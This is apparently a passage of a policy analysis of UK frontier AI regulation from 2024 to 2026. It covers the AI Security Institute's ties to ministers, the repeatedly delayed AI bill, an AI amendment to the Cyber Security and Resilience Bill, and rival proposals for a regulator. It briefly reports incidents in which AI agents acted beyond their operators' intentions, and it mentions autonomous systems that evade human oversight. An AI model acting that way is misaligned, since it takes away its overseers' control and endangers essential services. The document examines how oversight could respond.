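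Kyle's statement was not a response to Khlaaf, but it gives the government's case for those partnerships, which is that working with the companies lets officials run scientifically informed tests. The institute can also reply that it does not certify any system, but a defence ministry eager to buy one could still treat the absence of a bad result as approval. Khlaaf was warning about what might happen, and did not cite a case in which the institute had been lenient with a military system.

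The renaming may have been a gesture towards Washington, but its timing is only circumstantial evidence of Kyle's motive. The change came less than a month after Donald Trump returned to office, and the American institute lost "safety" from its own name four months later. Kyle also praised US companies for having "led the way" on security risks, though in the same statement he insisted on scrutinising models wherever they came from.

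Whatever their motive, ministers were able to change what the institute studies by announcing it. They also have a stake in its test results. Kyle opened his statement on the renaming by promoting a plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI companies, and Computer Weekly describes a government partnership with Google DeepMind that is meant to help streamline the state. Ministers would not welcome a damning result about a company they are courting. None of the critics here names a result that a minister suppressed or altered, but such interference would be hard to detect because the institute is free to withhold findings.

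The people at the top are also close to the government. Henry de Zoete used to advise a prime minister. Leung was the Prime Minister's AI adviser while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and since September 2026 she has been security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce as well as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office. These ties help warnings reach ministers quickly, but they make it harder to tell the institute's scientific judgement from the government's political judgement.

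The November letter reached Burnham on a Sunday, and on the Monday he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee while setting out his principles for an international agreement on AI. He credited the institute, along with the AI companies and other leaders, with prompting his intervention, so its scientists may well have changed a prime minister's mind. But Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of his agenda for the G20, and a grave warning suited that plan. Because he was glad to read the letter aloud, it is a weak test of the institute's independence, and a finding that embarrassed him would be a better one.

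## The promised AI bill and the rival proposals for legal powers

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", the companies whose models the institute tests. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie now wants the party to keep that promise. The wording was fairly precise about which companies the law would cover but not about what they would have to do. Either a duty to publish a safety plan or a ban on releasing a model would have counted as binding regulation.

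### How the bill slipped

The government weakened its promise within a fortnight of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish" legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". They listed no AI bill, but they did list a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which two years later became the government's main route for legislating on AI risk.

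In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the promised bill would come in 2025, make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, and put the institute on a statutory footing, at arm's length from ministers. That would have protected the institute and strengthened its access to models, but Kyle did not propose a power to stop a model's release.

The Guardian reported the first long delay in February 2025. Ministers had meant to publish a short bill before Christmas requiring companies to hand over their models for testing. Labour sources no longer expected it before the summer, because the government wanted to align itself with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

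In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year, this time because Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also dealt with the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The fairly simple testing duty would therefore have to wait until ministers had also settled the bitter dispute over copyright.

Later that year a witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute told a parliamentary committee of rumours that the consultation on the bill had slipped "into the new year", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The witness expected a very narrow bill because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". That scope is hard to reconcile with a comprehensive bill, and ministers had probably not decided what the bill was for.

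The parliamentary session that opened with the 2026 King's Speech has brought no frontier AI bill either. By then ministers were defending the absence of a law as a matter of principle. In April, a parliamentarian asked whether independent safety assessments should come before the development of AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, with the institute supplying evidence about the risks. Westminster Brief reports that in May a minister gave a similar answer to a question about voluntary commitments and added that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers over unregulated chatbots.

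Regulation at the point of use means that the medical regulator deals with AI in medicine, the financial regulator with AI in banking, and so on. This works quite well for everyday harms, which depend on how each product uses a model, but badly for harms that a model causes before it reaches any product. The summer's incidents all arose in testing or development. Ritchie argues for rules on the models themselves. He concedes that the 2024 promise relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, but says that models now have those abilities: Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event.

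### Burnham's first months

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. As he prepared to take office, he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, but events soon made it one.

On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament how the government would respond to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions. He offered £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one on responding to agent incidents, and said ministers would consider clarifying or strengthening existing cyber security codes and guidance. He did not mention a frontier AI bill. He believed existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If he is right, that supports improving guidance, but it also supports making good practice compulsory, since some of the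 world's most expert organisations had failed to follow it voluntarily.

Others wanted much more. The same day, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers had called for an "AI kill switch", meaning emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action on a different set of harms, including discrimination and sexualised deepfakes. The committee objected that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent risks. A power over model releases would do little about that, so calls to regulate AI companies cover at least two separate demands.

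Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

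Four days later, ministers moved towards legislation. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He planned to legislate through the cyber bill. He had no power to order developers to withhold systems whose risks they could not control, but he asked them to do so, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

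### The amendment to the cyber bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill also covers data centres and managed IT providers, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises fines.

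Ministers tabled their AI amendment on 19 October 2026. It is meant to let the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers will consult industry before setting the details in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act), including which incidents count and what developers would have to hand over.

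One critic, Smith (2026), writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with "very broad discretion" to inspect them and test their platforms. The government describes a narrower aim. A week before the amendment, the Cabinet Office spoke of protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities, including from autonomous systems that evade human oversight. A government factsheet of 3 November reportedly confines the powers to essential services.

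The two descriptions are compatible, because Smith is describing where a company can be based and the government is describing what the powers protect. A clause can cover a company in California and still apply only when its systems endanger a British hospital. It would be of little use if it left out foreign companies, since most of the leading models come from abroad. So "sweeping" is a fair description of the clause's geographic reach, but probably not of its subject. Smith's worry about discretion is more convincing, because a future minister could write broader rules than the present one intends, within whatever limits the Act sets.

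Suppose an agent running on a model from Northmoor, the fictional developer, breaks into a British water company. By the government's account, the amendment would let officials find out how it happened and act to prevent a repeat. That would improve on the present system, in which they depend on Northmoor's cooperation. But a power aimed at learning from incidents is a poor substitute for testing the model before release. The government also said in October that it would look at reporting of near misses, which could bring some warnings earlier.

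The amendment did not satisfy the business committee, which had said it would assess the bill's new protections. A month after ministers tabled it, the committee still listed statutory access to models and a power to halt deployment among the gaps in British law. This is only modest evidence about the clause, since the amendment cannot close a gap until Parliament passes it.

On 30 November, with the bill still before Parliament, the government promised another amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether government services should come under the new rules. The promise followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham said appeared to have involved AI.

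### Three designs for a regulator

The rival proposals of 2026 go well beyond the cyber bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its plan on 13 July. It praised the AI Safety Institute's technical ability but said it was disconnected from regulatory action, leaving the state able to identify a risk but not prevent it, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

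ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), proposes making the institute the regulator. The Labour MP Alex Sobel says that more than 125 parliamentarians, including him, recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. They may not all want the institute to be the regulator.

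The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It favours a regulator separate from the institute.

| Proposal | Footing | Access | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute (July 2026) | A new, dedicated regulator | Regulator can compel access for testing | Regulator can set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm |
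| ControlAI | The institute becomes the regulator | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI | Aims to prevent superintelligence altogether |
| Commons business committee (November 2026) | A regulator separate from the institute | Statutory powers | Powers to restrict or halt deployment, with controls on in-house use |

The committee's plan is the broadest. The committee, whose members come from three parties, agreed the report on 10 November, four weeks after the inquiry's first hearing. At that hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that led them to leave, and representatives of four developers then responded, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

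The MPs found ten gaps in British law. Nobody has defined which harms are acceptable. Before releasing a model, developers need not give outsiders access to it or show evidence that it is safe, and no independent body has to verify their claims. Controls on training and in-house use are insufficient. Nobody can halt a deployment, safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. Redress for people who suffer harm and protection for whistleblowers are also inadequate.

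The gap in definitions affects several of the others. A regulator with a power to stop Northmoor's release needs a standard to apply, but *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The burden of proof also matters. Requiring the regulator to prove that the model is dangerous would benefit Northmoor whenever the tests missed something, but no company could meet a requirement to prove that its model is safe, because tests cannot show that. A workable law would probably require something in between, such as evidence that particular safeguards withstand a particular level of attack. Parliament could put the principle in an Act and let the regulator update the level.

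The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British workplace safety law similarly places a general duty on employers without listing every hazard in advance. Such a duty would suit a technology whose dangers change quickly, but companies would learn exactly what it requires only as regulators and courts applied it.

### Should the testers also enforce the rules?

A large practical advantage of ControlAI's design is that the institute already employs the experts. A new regulator would have to compete for the same small group of people, at public-sector pay, or send every technical question to the institute and wait for an answer.

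However, if the institute had legal powers, developers might treat its researchers as inspectors and stop confiding in them. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. If it also issued fines, it would have a reason to defend its past decisions when its new research undermined them.

The separate regulator that the committee suggests would deal with most of this. British aviation is a precedent. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes to prevent more of them and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The investigators still have legal powers to obtain evidence. An institute could therefore have a power to compel access without becoming an enforcement body, although developers would still worry about which findings it passed on.

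How much cooperation Britain would lose by legislating is uncertain. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that Anthropic had given the institute, and very few others, access to Mythos and Fable before their launch (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is a strong example for supporters of the voluntary system. A law might have made the companies less open in June, but the voluntary system gave Britain no recourse when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September.

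Putting the institute on a statutory footing could improve its accountability even without giving it new powers. In a letter of 7 September published by UK Parliament, Byrne complained that the institute had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs were away. The institute was changing its leadership and investigating its own incident that summer, which may explain the delay. An Act could require it to report to Parliament regularly, even during busy periods.

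### Reach and growth

The committee concedes that companies in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models. This seriously weakens any British power to stop them, though less so for companies that want to sell in Britain. American developers also have to consider their own government, as the White House's intervention in September showed.

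Chinese open-weight models are harder to regulate. Once a company in China has published one, British officials can't recall the copies, and there may be no British office to fine. The committee notes that such models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Britain could still regulate the hospitals and banks that use them, and the committee also suggests criminalising the use of models to cause harm. Neither measure would stop a criminal abroad, which is partly why the MPs also want an international convention.

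The most pessimistic version of the growth objection is that developers would avoid Britain or launch their products there late. That fear helped to delay the bill in 2025. But a speaker in Parliament in January 2026 complained instead that companies had to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" while remaining "in a state of flux", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. The speaker wanted to strengthen the institute without impeding growth. The complaint is an argument against heavy regulation, but at least as much against announcing a bill and then leaving companies uncertain for two years.

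Supporters of regulation reply that people will not use AI they do not trust. In a Lords debate in June, recorded by Parallel Parliament, one peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The business committee makes the same case, citing estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. However, those figures measure the possible value of AI, not how regulation would affect it. They would support the committee's plan only if its rules increased adoption by more than they slowed the arrival of new models.

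Narayan also accepts that adoption depends on trust. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, he told a parliamentary committee after a trip to India that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off. He also argued that static regulation may not suit AI. The business committee likewise wants more flexible regulation, but it and Narayan disagree about whether to create legal powers now and adjust the rules later, or to wait until the rules are clearer.

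### The letters of 29 and 30 November

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he read parts of their letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The passages Burnham read out include no recommendation on whether to legislate or what a law should contain.

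Burnham told the MPs that humans must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI should be a force for good. He also set out his position in a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). According to the transcript posted by Byrne, Burnham said some people in the AI companies had told him that intervention was needed. If they meant it, there is less reason than before to fear losing the companies' cooperation, though a company can favour regulation in general and still resist a particular notice.

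Byrne welcomed the principles, saying they echoed his committee's report. The two overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, but the committee wants British law to require these, while Burnham presented his principles as the start of an international conversation. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and repeated that the cyber bill would pass. The Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's expertise. The office did not announce a frontier AI bill, a new regulator or a power to compel access.

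Burnham's remarks were not a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth*, and the government had not published one by early December 2026. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so the reply is due by 18 January 2027.
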